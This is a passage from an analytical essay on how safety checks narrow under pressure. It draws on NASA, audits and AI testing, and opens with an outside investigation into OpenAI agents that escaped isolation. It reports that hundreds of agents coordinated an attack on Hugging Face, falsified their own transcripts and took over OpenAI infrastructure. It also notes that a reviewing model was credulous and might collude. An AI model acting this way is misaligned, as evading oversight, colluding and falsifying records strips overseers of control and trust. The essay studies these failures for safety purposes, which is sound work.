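OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a high-level description of the scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. A statement at the front says that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the investigators' conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response.

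Wijk and colleagues also admit in a footnote that knowing a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. METR had accepted tighter control in 2025, when it reviewed OpenAI's fine-tuning tests under a nondisclosure agreement and disclosed that OpenAI had to review and approve its post.

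### How the evidence grew

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts. They asked for more during the first visit, and OpenAI provided about 200 others along with a full copy of the message board, which arrived late on the last day. In the draft they wrote afterwards, they said they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

OpenAI had picked the roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face or of the software flaws that agents had used. This search was a sensible way to find obvious attackers quickly, but the investigators couldn't tell how many other agents it had missed. On 3 August they asked for broader data, but said they were willing to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose not to collect it because collecting everything would take substantial extra time.

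During their second visit, the investigators checked how much of the attack their 285 transcripts covered. They took 100 random messages from the board, found 15 that concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. They submitted a revised report on 7 August with a warning that they might be missing important events. OpenAI then repeated the check with 2,000 messages. It found about 300 that clearly dealt with attacking Hugging Face and traced a quarter of those. Allowing for matches it had missed, it estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. On 12 August it invited the investigators back to analyse a fuller set. They had asked for broader data nine days earlier without success, so the measurement probably helped to persuade OpenAI.

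The new set followed a much simpler rule. It contained every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the location of the main message board. Of these, 1,074 came from the main model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released publicly. The earlier transcripts brought the total to about 1,300. Outsiders can understand this rule and see what it would leave out, such as an agent that never used the board.

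Several conclusions changed as a result:

- How organised the agents were. After the second visit the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. With the fuller set they could work out who had written and read each message, and they reconstructed projects involving hundreds of agents.
- Who had organised the work. The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing in messages, and the investigators had taken it for a stage of some project. They learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name, usually that of a major coordinator.
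- Whether the records were reliable. They discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had not picked up.

Greenblatt wrote that the team's understanding of what had happened and of the agents' goals "shifted greatly" on the last visit (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). The published report concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. In July, The Decoder had described their goal as stealing the test's solutions. If the investigators had stopped after the planned two days, they would have had to publish a much more tentative report that left out the falsified transcripts and described a major coordinator as a project stage.

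### Checking what was missing

On the third visit the investigators repeated their completeness check on the larger set. It worked as follows:

1. They drew 100 messages at random from those that agents had posted on the main board between 7 and 13 July, leaving out fragments of files.
2. For each message, they told an AI agent to search all the transcripts for the exact point at which somebody wrote it.
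3. If the search failed, the AI agent had to try again by other methods, such as looking for the writer's name or for a script that could have produced the message.
4. They counted how many messages they could trace to an exact action, how many only to an agent, and how many to neither.

The AI agent found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found the agent that had probably written the message but not the action, for example because the transcript ended too early. It couldn't trace the remaining message.

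From this, Wijk and colleagues estimate that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. They estimate that the transcripts recorded only a bit over 90 percent of the activity, because many transcripts had gaps. Some gaps occurred when an agent's computing environment reset and erased the recent record. A separate calculation suggested that these resets had erased the record of 3 to 4 percent of the activity, which is consistent with the lower estimate.

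With a sample of only 100, 93 successes are compatible with a true share of about 86 to 97 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Mistakes by the AI agent add further uncertainty. In the earlier check, it traced three of the 15 messages about the attack, but OpenAI later found six. The agent had missed matches, which made the data look less complete than they were. False matches would make the data look more complete than they were.

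The check starts from messages on one board, so it can't detect anything that left no message there. Agents also shared information elsewhere, such as through outside file-sharing services and Hugging Face's own datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 percent of the unauthorised communication through its package service, which the investigators thought plausible but did not examine carefully. Agents might also have deleted messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, since they had gained the necessary rights by the 19th. The investigators saw no successful deletion and thought it unlikely.

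Even a complete set of transcripts for 7 to 13 July would not cover May or the attack on OpenAI's own network after 13 July. The 90 percent figure also refers to what the investigators held, which was far more than they could read.

### An AI model reads the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. A person reading at an ordinary speed needs about 50 hours for a million tokens, so three people couldn't have read even a handful of the longest transcripts in six days. The investigators instead relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the transcripts, classified what they found, and picked out passages for the humans to read. Roughly 5 percent of the agents in the attack also ran on Sol.

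The AI agents searched all 1,300 transcripts twelve times, for different kinds of behaviour, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators did not have time to read all of it. They say they used little of the analysis from the searches on large joint projects and on team structures. For a third search, on evading security checks, they mainly used examples from the version they had run on the 285 transcripts. A reader who knew only the number of searches and transcripts would overestimate how much a human had considered.

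Wijk and colleagues describe several errors they eventually caught. One AI agent left out a lot of data when it drew an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for tampered transcripts found 96 but missed several cases, including one by the agent that had set up the message board. The investigators expect they missed other errors, and think a reasonable human with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the ones they found.

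The reviewing model also tended to believe the agents it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. An AI agent's summary of the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI agent to recheck the episode, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the other agents on the message board had approved it. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous", The Indian Express reports. Such errors directly affect the investigators' ability to determine how the agents reasoned and whether they concealed their actions.

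The investigators could check some of the AI's work against known answers. The transcripts didn't record when each action took place, so the AI agents built a tool to estimate the times. In about 139,000 cases where the investigators already knew the time, the tool's median error was 12 seconds, although its worst estimate was about nine hours out. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions to test it. The investigators had no known answers about an agent's motives, so they could only spot-check the AI's judgements about them. They found this hard because both the evidence and the AI's reports on it were difficult to follow.

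Sol might also have lied to protect the other agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that Cotra said the team did not believe this had happened but could not confirm it. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thinks that will probably change with future models. A second review by another developer's model would have made shared blind spots less likely, though OpenAI might have objected to sending its transcripts to a competitor.

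Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", but the investigators say a similar study would have been completely infeasible in the time without AI. They could have read a small random sample of transcripts themselves, and would probably have understood those better. But joint projects would have been much harder to find that way, because each was spread across many agents' transcripts. With more time, they could have done both and used the human reading of the sample to measure how often Sol was wrong.

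### The dispute over independence

Jackson and Ford give OpenAI credit for inviting outsiders and accept that it may have had legitimate reasons for some of the limits. But they object that OpenAI, which built the model and let it escape, also chose the investigators and decided what they could see. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI make a similar point in an article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. As far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so at OpenAI's discretion, and they would prefer a federal investigator with legal powers.

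Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, criticized the investigation's narrow scope. He told the New York Times that it covered a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thinks the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure is probably better evidence of how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. OpenAI's technical report covers the takeover, but the investigators did not see the report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

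OpenAI cited intellectual property as the reason for several redactions, including details of how it trained and used the main model. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, doesn't accept this as a reason to keep outsiders away. She points out that makers of nuclear and aircraft systems also care about their intellectual property and still give outsiders access.

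The investigators' main defence is that they declared the limits of their inquiry. They list the excluded questions near the front of the report, mark the redactions and explain how they chose and read their evidence. They also praise OpenAI for providing more data when they asked, and call the exercise "an excellent precedent". An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company would use what it had learned to support future investigations better. The inquiry roughly matches the quick, narrow kind that METR had described in July as a way to establish basic facts.

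The findings were useful and unflattering to OpenAI, which suggests that the company didn't control the conclusions. The investigators reported that about 1,200 agents had communicated when they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent tried to do so.

The analysis was therefore more independent than the choice of questions. The report is good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, with some doubt about their motives because of the AI review. It provides no independent evidence that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or that its promised reforms will work, although someone who hears that outsiders investigated the attack could easily assume it does.

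A longer stay would have let the investigators read more and catch more of Sol's mistakes. But it wouldn't have let them answer the questions that the agreement had ruled out before the first visit. Jackson and Ford report that Cotra, who had spent six days working under these terms, wrote afterwards that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to bring in outside investigators or share data voluntarily.

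## Why scope narrows, and how far resources explain it

The Hugging Face investigation was narrow partly for lack of time and partly because of OpenAI's terms. Most of the seven cases similarly involve both shortages and other causes. In the table, "substitute" means what people measured or asked instead of the intended question.

| Case | Resource in short supply | Intended question | Substitute used | Declared? | Rival explanation |
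|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA and foam loss | Money, staff, time before the Node 2 launch | Could foam endanger the shuttle? | How much repair work will it cause? | No | Belief that foam was harmless |
| Financial audits | Budgeted hours, time before deadlines | Is there enough evidence that the accounts are right? | Signed-off steps, smaller samples | No | Firm culture that accepts shortcuts |
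| OpenAI's model tests | Calendar time | What is the worst the model can do? | Automated tests, near-final versions | Mostly for written rules, not for testing time | Competition |
| Anthropic's research threshold | Tests hard enough for new models | Can the model do a researcher's job? | Staff opinion, comparisons, pace of progress | Yes, with much of the evidence redacted | Rapid progress in the models, secrecy |
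| US government testing | Money, staff, access | How dangerous are new models before release? | Tests of Chinese models already released | In each report, but not as a change of programme | Politics |
| OpenAI's incident response | Possibly staff at weekends | Are the agents still contained? | Does the service work again? | Not until August | Misclassification as a software fault |
| Hugging Face investigation | Days on site, access to the main model | Why did the agents attack, and will the fixes work? | What did the agents do from 7 to 13 July? | Yes, in detail | OpenAI's control of the terms |

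OpenAI's incident response and the Hugging Face investigation were narrow from the start, so they aren't strictly examples of drift. In all seven cases, a check turned out to be narrow. Without a matching set of organisations that lost resources but kept their checks intact, nobody can use these cases to estimate how often a shortage leads to narrowing, though they are more useful for working out how it happens.

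### Effort moves to visible tasks

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. They started from a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

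In a simple version of the model, the worker spends t₁ hours on a measurable task and t₂ on an unmeasurable one. The strain on the worker, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on the total hours. The employer sees x, a noisy measure of t₁, and pays αx + β, where α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed wage. An extra hour is equally tiring in either task but raises the worker's pay only in the measurable one, so with any positive bonus the worker puts all their effort into that task. If α is zero, the worker has no reason to favour either task and is willing to divide the time as the employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that when the unmeasurable task is essential, the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus. They assume that people will do a certain amount of work without one.

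The paper is about pay rather than budget cuts, but a required checklist can work like a bonus because a manager can see when an item is unfinished but not when nobody had time to try an idea.

Suppose evaluators have 100 hours to test a model. They spend 50 on a required checklist and 50 on an open-ended search for dangers that nobody has listed. Their manager then cuts the total to 60 hours. The checklist still takes 50, which leaves 10 for the search. Total hours have fallen by 40 percent and search hours by 80 percent, but the checklist is still 100 percent complete. A cut to 50 hours would end the search without changing the checklist result.

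If the checklist takes a share s of the original hours and the budget falls by a share c, the search loses a share c/(1 − s) of its hours, until none are left. When the checklist takes 70 of 100 hours, a 30 percent cut ends the search. Adding required items without adding hours has a similar effect, so a reform that lengthens the checklist could leave evaluators knowing less about unexpected dangers.

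Testers who lose 80 percent of their search hours may lose less than 80 percent of their discoveries, since they may find the most obvious problems early. But testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months of testing, so the later hours can matter a great deal.

This mechanism fits the auditors who moved hours towards the accounts they expected inspectors to examine. It also fits OpenAI's decision to run automated tests on every covered model and make expert deep dives optional. It doesn't explain why NASA's managers refused to get pictures of Columbia. The engineers wanted to do the open-ended work, and no checklist was using up their time.

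Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest a partial remedy: giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. An evaluation team could do this by assigning some people only to search. A manager could still cut their hours, but would have to do so openly.

### Goodhart's law

In the 100-hour example, the checklist result is true but incomplete. Goodhart's law describes a further problem, which is that people judged by a number may improve it without improving what it was supposed to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to raise her own performance rating. The scores no longer showed what her pupils knew. Auditors' time records become unreliable in the same way when staff leave out hours to stay within their budgets.

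*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) describes two ways this could happen in AI testing. Developers competing to look safe may favour tests of risks that shrink as models become more capable. Staff who have dismissed an alarm as false may also design new tests to justify the dismissal, especially when a deadline is close.

Goodhart's law explains less about Anthropic's saturated tests, which could lose their value because the models got better, even if nobody aimed at the scores. Anthropic could deal with saturation by paying for harder tests, but new tests wouldn't stop people from learning to aim at those scores too.

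### Speed against thoroughness

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel describes an efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. People rarely have time to be as thorough as the rules demand, so they use shortcuts that normally work. On his account, the same shortcuts that get ordinary work done on time sometimes lead to accidents.

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen similarly argues in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) that people practically never follow rules to the letter, and points out that civil servants can go on strike by doing exactly what the rules say. Even in nuclear power stations, researchers repeatedly found operators modifying their instructions, often for reasons that made sense given their workload. Rule writers usually think about one task at a time, although the people following the rules have several to do at once.

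The idea that people trade thoroughness for speed fits the junior auditor who checks 36 invoices instead of 60 well. It may also apply to the OpenAI staff who traced the scanning on 27 June to a hacking test and advised that it could continue. They had found an explanation that would usually be enough. However, the idea is hard to disprove, because almost any failure looks like such a trade-off afterwards. Managers also can't use it to predict which shortcut will prove dangerous. And organisations don't always choose speed. In 2024 Anthropic made its tests less frequent on the grounds that this would allow more thorough ones.

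### Movement towards the safety boundary

Rasmussen explained why many small, reasonable decisions tend to move an organisation in the same direction. He pictured its possible ways of working as a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, gives staff more work than they can accept if it crosses the second, and loses control of the hazard if it crosses the third. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff save effort to avoid overload. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the third boundary.

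People may not notice how close they are to an accident, because hazardous systems usually have several layers of protection. If one layer fails or someone skips it, the others still work and nothing visibly goes wrong. One department's margin for error therefore depends on which protections other departments have already given up. Rasmussen finds this pattern in the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. People in different parts of the shipping business had made separate decisions about loading, passenger numbers, schedules and docking. Each was trying to save money or time in their own area, and none could see how the decisions would combine.

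Rasmussen also warns that people often adapt to a safety improvement in ways that offset its benefit. OpenAI's automated tests are a possible example. A company that can repeat a month's tests in a day could use the time saved to test further or to release the model sooner, and competition favours an earlier release.

*Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* attempts to simulate Rasmussen’s account on a computer, and reproduces the drift he described under a variety of scenarios. This shows that his idea is coherent, but it is weak evidence about real organisations because the researchers built the simulation from his description. Rasmussen’s own evidence came largely from accidents, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, so we can learn little from it about organisations that cut costs and stayed safe.

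NASA's record fits this theory well, because it had tight budgets, a fixed date and a long run of safe landings. Anthropic's fits less well. Its models kept improving while its tests stayed the same, so its testers ended up closer to the boundary without having to relax anything. OpenAI's pauses over Astra also fit less well, because they went against the commercial pressure. Rasmussen accepted that safety campaigns can push an organisation back from the boundary, but thought they worked only as long as somebody kept pushing.

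### Normalisation of deviance

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance in a 1996 book on the Challenger accident. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* defines it as the process by which departures from norms, such as safety rules, become ingrained in an organisation. At NASA the departure was erosion of the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers investigated the first erosion, thought they understood it, and accepted it, then accepted it again when it recurred. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says that NASA staff "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

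In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the warnings didn't cause more alarm. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less damage or none, which made engineers think they had fixed the problem. Some incidents were so unusual that nobody expected them to recur, while others were so frequent that they seemed normal. Safe landings reinforced the belief that the shuttle could fly with these faults.

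The theory casts doubt on a lack of resources as a full explanation. According to Psych Safety, a website that summarises safety research, Vaughan rejected the common account in which managers under schedule and budget pressure knowingly overrode the engineers. She found that the managers had broken no rules and had not knowingly risked lives. People who believe a fault is harmless probably won't spend extra money investigating it.

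But Vaughan does give resources a role. She describes a "culture of production" at NASA, in which managers would stop flights for an obvious danger, such as a cracked fuel duct, but would not spend the time and money to fully study an ambiguous one. In her account, budgets and schedules influenced how strong a warning had to be before anyone acted on it.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reached similar conclusions about foam, but this isn't independent confirmation. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that Vaughan largely wrote the relevant chapter of the Board's report.

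The AI cases only partly support the normalisation explanation. Some of OpenAI's testers called the shorter tests reckless, so they hadn't come to see them as normal. Anthropic wrote that its evidence was more subjective than it would like. Normalisation would be further along if employees had stopped making such remarks.

### How the baseline moves

Normalisation is easier when people compare each decision with the previous one instead of the original standard. If a testing programme loses 10 percent of its remaining work every year, each loss looks small and managers can defend it as a modest saving. After five years, however, only 59 percent of the original work remains (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Annual reports that measure completion against that year's plan will still show 100 percent each time.

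Last year's scope becomes this year's baseline partly because it is the easiest baseline to find. An audit manager who budgets from last year's recorded hours will repeat last year's shortcuts. Anthropic's comparisons between models carry a related risk, because small increases in ability could add up over several releases even if each new model looks similar to the one before.

An organisation can also write the narrower practice into its rules, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it limited its commitment on fine-tuning. Anyone who starts from the new version will see a company following its policy. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their old versions public, so outsiders can still find the earlier baseline.

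Baselines can also rise, usually after an accident. NASA made many improvements after Challenger, but Vaughan reports that it never gave its new safety office the direct authority investigators recommended. She also reports that later budget and political decisions helped undo other reforms. Schedule pressure and too little concern about unexpected faults had returned before the Columbia accident, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003).

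### How limited testing delays a warning

Narrower tests do most harm when a model crosses a dangerous threshold and nobody notices. In their 2024 paper, Bova and colleagues calculate how likely this is. They assume that all dangers can be placed on a single scale and that tests never raise a false alarm. Each part of the scale has a test sensitivity, r, which reflects how well the tests detect that level of danger. If the threshold is y\* and the model's true level is y, the chance that every relevant test misses the crossing is:

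P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y\* to y

The calculation adds up the sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the model's true level. The larger the total, the smaller the chance of missing that the model has crossed the threshold.

In the paper's example, the threshold is 5 and the scale ends at 10. A constant sensitivity of 0.5 reproduces the results for the weaker of two testers. By the time the model reaches 10, the sensitivity summed from the threshold onward is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and the chance that this tester has missed the crossing is e⁻²·⁵, or about 8 percent.

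Suppose the testers lack the resources to design tests for anything above level 6, and sensitivity there falls to 0.1. The total is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and the chance of a miss rises to about 41 percent. A tester who starts with four times the sensitivity, and whose sensitivity also drops to 0.1 above level 6, has only about a 9 percent chance of missing the crossing. But if the threshold is above level 6, both testers have more than an 80 percent chance of missing it.

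When the weaker tester detects the crossing, the average delay is 1.5 time steps with full testing and 1.27 after the cut. The average falls because the tester now misses many of the crossings it would have caught late. An organisation that tracked only how quickly it confirmed dangers could wrongly conclude that its testing had improved.

Bova and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration. They also simulate a developer that funds new tests generously at first and then cuts back under competitive pressure. The early tests keep the developer's estimates accurate for a while, so people may trust the tests most right before the estimates fall far behind, which happens just after the threshold.

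Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, applied the idea to real data on AI abilities and testing costs. His simulation covers 2025 to 2030 and rests on these assumptions:

- The length of task that AI systems can complete doubles about every seven months, the trend in METR's data at the time.
- A task that takes a person twice as long costs about twice as much to run as a test.
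- A full evaluation ranges from tasks that the model completes 90 percent of the time to tasks that it completes 10 percent of the time.
- When money is short, evaluators drop the hardest tasks first.
- The danger threshold is the ability to complete, half the time, tasks that take a person 2²⁰ seconds, or about 12 days.

Under the cost assumption, the hardest tasks use most of the budget. If an evaluation had tasks ranging from one hour to 64 hours, spread evenly across doublings of length, halving its budget would force the evaluators to drop every task above about 32 hours. They would still have about 84 percent of their tasks, so a simple count would make the cut look small.

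Bova compared two ways of scoring the results. The first, which resembles common practice, adds up the share of tasks solved at each level and gives harder tasks more weight. With this score, evaluators detected the crossing on time only when they had close to a full budget. As the budget shrank, they detected it later and were increasingly likely not to detect it at all by 2030. The second method, which METR uses, fits a curve to the model's success on tasks of different lengths and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. With this method, even large budget cuts did not delay detection.

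The comparison favours METR's method because the simulated models follow the same kind of curve that the method fits. A real model that did well on short tasks and suddenly failed on long ones, or the reverse, could make the method's results inaccurate. Bova's seven-month trend may also be too slow, since METR later found that Anthropic's models had started improving nearly twice as fast as before. With faster progress, a delay of a few months would let a model get further past the threshold.

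Still, the result suggests that better methods can make up for some of the lost funding. The simulated delay also resembles Anthropic's late recognition that its research had accelerated, though that delay was probably due more to the difficulty of measuring progress than to a shortage of funds.

### Resources against the rival explanations

One way to test the resource explanation is to ask whether more money, staff or time alone would have changed the check. For auditors it probably would have, although firm culture also matters. NASA's managers at Kennedy refused a final review of the shuttle's engines because they lacked staff. The American and British institutes wrote in 2024 that more time and resources could have changed their findings. In each case, people knew what further work they wanted to do.

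Competition often causes the shortage of resources, so the two are often parts of one explanation for narrower scope. Bova and colleagues draw on economic models of technology races, in which the reward for being first leads developers to invest less and less in safety. OpenAI's short testing periods fit this pattern, so a larger safety budget would have helped only partly.

Competition may also affect what testers look for. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) claims that developers design evaluations to confirm that a product is ready to launch, not to find as many failures as possible. If that were generally true, longer tests would mostly produce more confirmation. But the paper infers this from commercial incentives without testing it, and OpenAI's own evaluators found that Astra had reached the company's highest danger level. Competition can affect outside checkers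 too. Rasmussen describes how, in the depressed shipping market of the 1980s, it neutralised the insurers and national authorities that were supposed to help keep ships safe.

Secrecy accounts for several limits that more money could not have removed. OpenAI excluded whole subjects from the Hugging Face investigation, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Vaughan describes a different problem, "structural secrecy", in which the way an organisation is divided keeps people from understanding a danger even though nobody is hiding it. NASA's senior reviewers depended on project teams for information, so they tended to approve what the teams had already accepted. Similarly, OpenAI's leaders didn't know in early July about a message board that other staff had seen in May. Hiring more responders would not have fixed this unless somebody had also put together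 what the different teams knew.

Political decisions can narrow scope through the budget or separately from it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) states that NASA did not create all of its constraints, and calls on the White House and Congress to recognise their part in the accident. The Board also blames NASA for keeping an ambitious programme after political support had weakened, instead of planning to do less. Politicians and managers both contributed to that shortage. The order to CAISI to stop publishing had little to do with money, and Britain's larger budget didn't get its institute access to Mythos 5.1.

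Misclassification is the hardest rival explanation to separate from a lack of resources, because it can come before a budget cut as well as after one. NASA treated the shuttle as an operational vehicle, something like an airliner, when it was still experimental. This belief helped justify the cuts, because a mature vehicle needs fewer inspections. The belief could have reduced both funding and inspections, so their falling together doesn't prove that the lack of funds caused the drop in inspections. Tight budgets could also have made the belief more attractive. The order is clearer in OpenAI's incident response. Staff treated a containment failure as a software fault, and nothing OpenAI has published suggests that they did so because they were short of money.

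On this evidence, shortages explain how much people check, and how deeply, better than they explain which question people ask or whether they publish the answer. Time matters more than money in several of the cases, and managers usually decide how much time there is.

### When narrowing is rational

Cutting back a safety check is sometimes reasonable. Every check uses hours that people could spend on something else, and some checks find almost nothing. If ten hours of one test have a 1 percent chance of revealing a serious fault, and ten hours of another have a 10 percent chance of revealing an equally serious one, an evaluator with only ten hours should drop the first test, because insisting on the original list would make people less safe. Reviewers found that NASA's early savings came mostly from real efficiencies, and staff at Kennedy agreed that some inspections were unnecessary.

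Rasmussen offers another argument for a narrower standard. He suggests that working close to a boundary everyone knows about may be safer than requiring a very wide margin, because people under pressure will erode the margin in unpredictable ways.

The argument for narrowing holds when these conditions are met:

- The people making the cut have evidence that the check finds little, beyond the fact that no accident has happened yet.
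- They spend the freed resources on something that reduces risk more, or the saving is worth the added risk.
- They know which other safeguards depend on the check.
- They narrow their claims to match, and tell everyone who relies on the result.
- They decide in advance what would make them restore the check, such as a new type of model or a near miss.
- The people who would bear the extra risk, or someone who represents them, have a say in the decision.

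The value of a second safeguard is easy to underestimate, because a clean record after it is dropped is only weak evidence that it was redundant. Suppose a serious fault occurs on one shuttle flight in 100, and two independent inspections each miss it one time in ten. Both miss it one time in 100, so a shuttle flies with an undetected fault once in 10,000 flights. If NASA drops one inspection, this happens once in 1,000 flights. The risk is ten times higher, but the entire shuttle programme up to Columbia's loss had only 113 flights. Even with a single inspection, there would have been roughly an 89 percent chance that none of those flights had an undetected fault.

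AI developers find the condition about who bears the risk hardest to meet. A company that releases a model two months early gets the revenue, while most of the harm from a missed danger would fall on other people. Releasing early could therefore be rational for shareholders even if it is bad for the public.

METR's 2025 review of OpenAI's fine-tuning tests met the condition on disclosure. Anthropic also announced that it would test less often, but made it hard for outsiders to check that it used the freed time well. NASA had no rule for restoring inspections as the shuttles aged. Auditors who sign off unfinished steps may sometimes be right that the work was unimportant, but they always fail the condition on disclosure, because they mislead their supervisors and the client's investors into thinking the work was done.

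## Measuring scope from internal records

To detect a gradual loss of scope, someone with access to the records has to compare each year's work with an older list of checks, not with that year's plan. They also need evidence of how much effort went into each check and whether it still finds faults.

### A list that nobody overwrites

Measuring scope starts with a dated list of the checks the organisation intended to carry out. Each entry gives the question, the systems and period it covers, how important it is, and what a full check would involve. People can add entries later but never delete or edit them. If a manager drops a check, the entry stays on the list with the date, the reason and the name of whoever decided.

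An organisation without such a list can often rebuild one from old plans, contracts and policies. For OpenAI's tests, the December 2023 framework would be a reasonable starting point. The choice of starting date affects the result, though. NASA may have had too many inspections in 1990, after the Challenger accident, so part of the later fall may have been a correction.

### Calculating coverage

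Coverage of the original list, C, can be written as a formula:

C = Σ(w × d) / Σw

Each check on the original list has an importance, w, and a depth reached, d, which runs from 0 (nobody did it) to 1 (someone did everything the entry describes). C is the sum of w × d over all these checks, divided by the sum of w.

For a countable task, depth is the fraction of the assigned work that was done, so an auditor who checked 36 of 60 assigned invoices reached a depth of 0.6. For work that is harder to count, the list should describe a few levels in advance. In a biological test, for example, 0.2 might mean automated questions only, 0.6 might add a week of attempts by experts, and 1 might also include a model fine-tuned for the purpose.

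The table follows a hypothetical team that tests AI models for three years.

| Check | Importance | Depth in year 1 | Depth in year 2 | Depth in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts seek help with a biological weapon | 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Attack on a practice network | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Long tasks without supervision | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Attempts to get around safeguards | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
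| Automated knowledge questions | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chemistry tasks | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Current plan completed** | | 6 of 6 (100%) | 5 of 5 (100%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| **Coverage of the original list** | 20 in total | 100% | 70% | 40% |

In year 2 the sum is 3 + 4 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 0 = 14 out of 20, or 70 percent. In year 3 it is 1 + 2 + 0 + 3 + 2 + 0 = 8, or 40 percent. The team finished every check in its current plan each year. Counting only ticks against the original list would still give 67 percent in year 3 (four of six), because the biological test gets a tick even without the experts.

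The weights are matters of opinion, so recalculating C with different ones is worthwhile. If all six checks count equally, coverage still falls, from 68 percent in year 2 to 45 percent in year 3, so the decline here doesn't depend on the weights. Someone other than the team's manager should set the weights before the work starts, because otherwise the manager could decide that whatever the team skipped was unimportant.

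A single average can also hide a serious gap. A team that did everything on this list except the chemistry tasks would still have 90 percent coverage. Any report of C should therefore name the checks with a depth of zero.

### Adding new threats

Suppose that in year 3 the team starts testing whether AI agents secretly cooperate. It gives the new check an importance of 5 and reaches a depth of 0.8, which adds 4 to the sum. The manager could now calculate coverage in three ways:

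- On the original six checks, it is 8/20, or 40 percent.
- On all seven checks, it is 12/25, or 48 percent.
- On the five checks in the current plan, it is 12/19, or 63 percent.

The 63 percent figure is misleading because it leaves out the two abandoned checks. The 40 percent figure measures how much of its original commitment the team still meets, and the 48 percent figure measures how well the team covers the dangers it now knows about. Publishing the last two figures together gives the team credit for the new test and still shows what it stopped doing.

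When a check becomes pointless, for instance because the company has withdrawn the product, the team can mark its entry as closed and report coverage with and without that entry. Lack of time is not a reason to close an entry.

### Effort per check

Once managers judge a team by C, its members have a reason to exaggerate depth, much as auditors sign off steps they haven't finished. Exaggeration is harder when managers can check records of effort, which most organisations already have in timesheets, computing bills and alert logs.

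| Measure | Warning sign | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours per check | Falls | Better tools or a familiar system |
| Days of access per model | Fall | A small update to a model already tested |
| Computing per check | Falls | More efficient software |
| Share of work that is automated | Rises | Experts have moved to new kinds of test |
| Deferred items | More of them, or older ones | Staff record minor items they used to ignore |
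| Alerts nobody examined | Rise | A faulty sensor sends duplicates |

Effort per check is more informative than total effort. If a team spends 400 expert hours on 20 checks one year and 300 hours on 25 checks the next, total hours fall by 25 percent, but hours per check fall by 40 percent, from 20 to 12.

The log should record each deferred item's original deadline and every extension. NASA's managers twice chose a deadline after the next launch for explaining the October 2002 foam strike, and a simple count of open actions wouldn't show that. A count of unexamined alerts would similarly miss the alert of 27 June 2026, which OpenAI's responders examined before letting the run continue, so the log should also record the reason for each dismissal.

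Effort figures don't show whether a check has become more efficient or less thorough. Hours may fall because a script now does in a minute what used to take a day, or because nobody reads the results any more. Someone has to test whether the check still catches faults to find out which.

### Planting known faults

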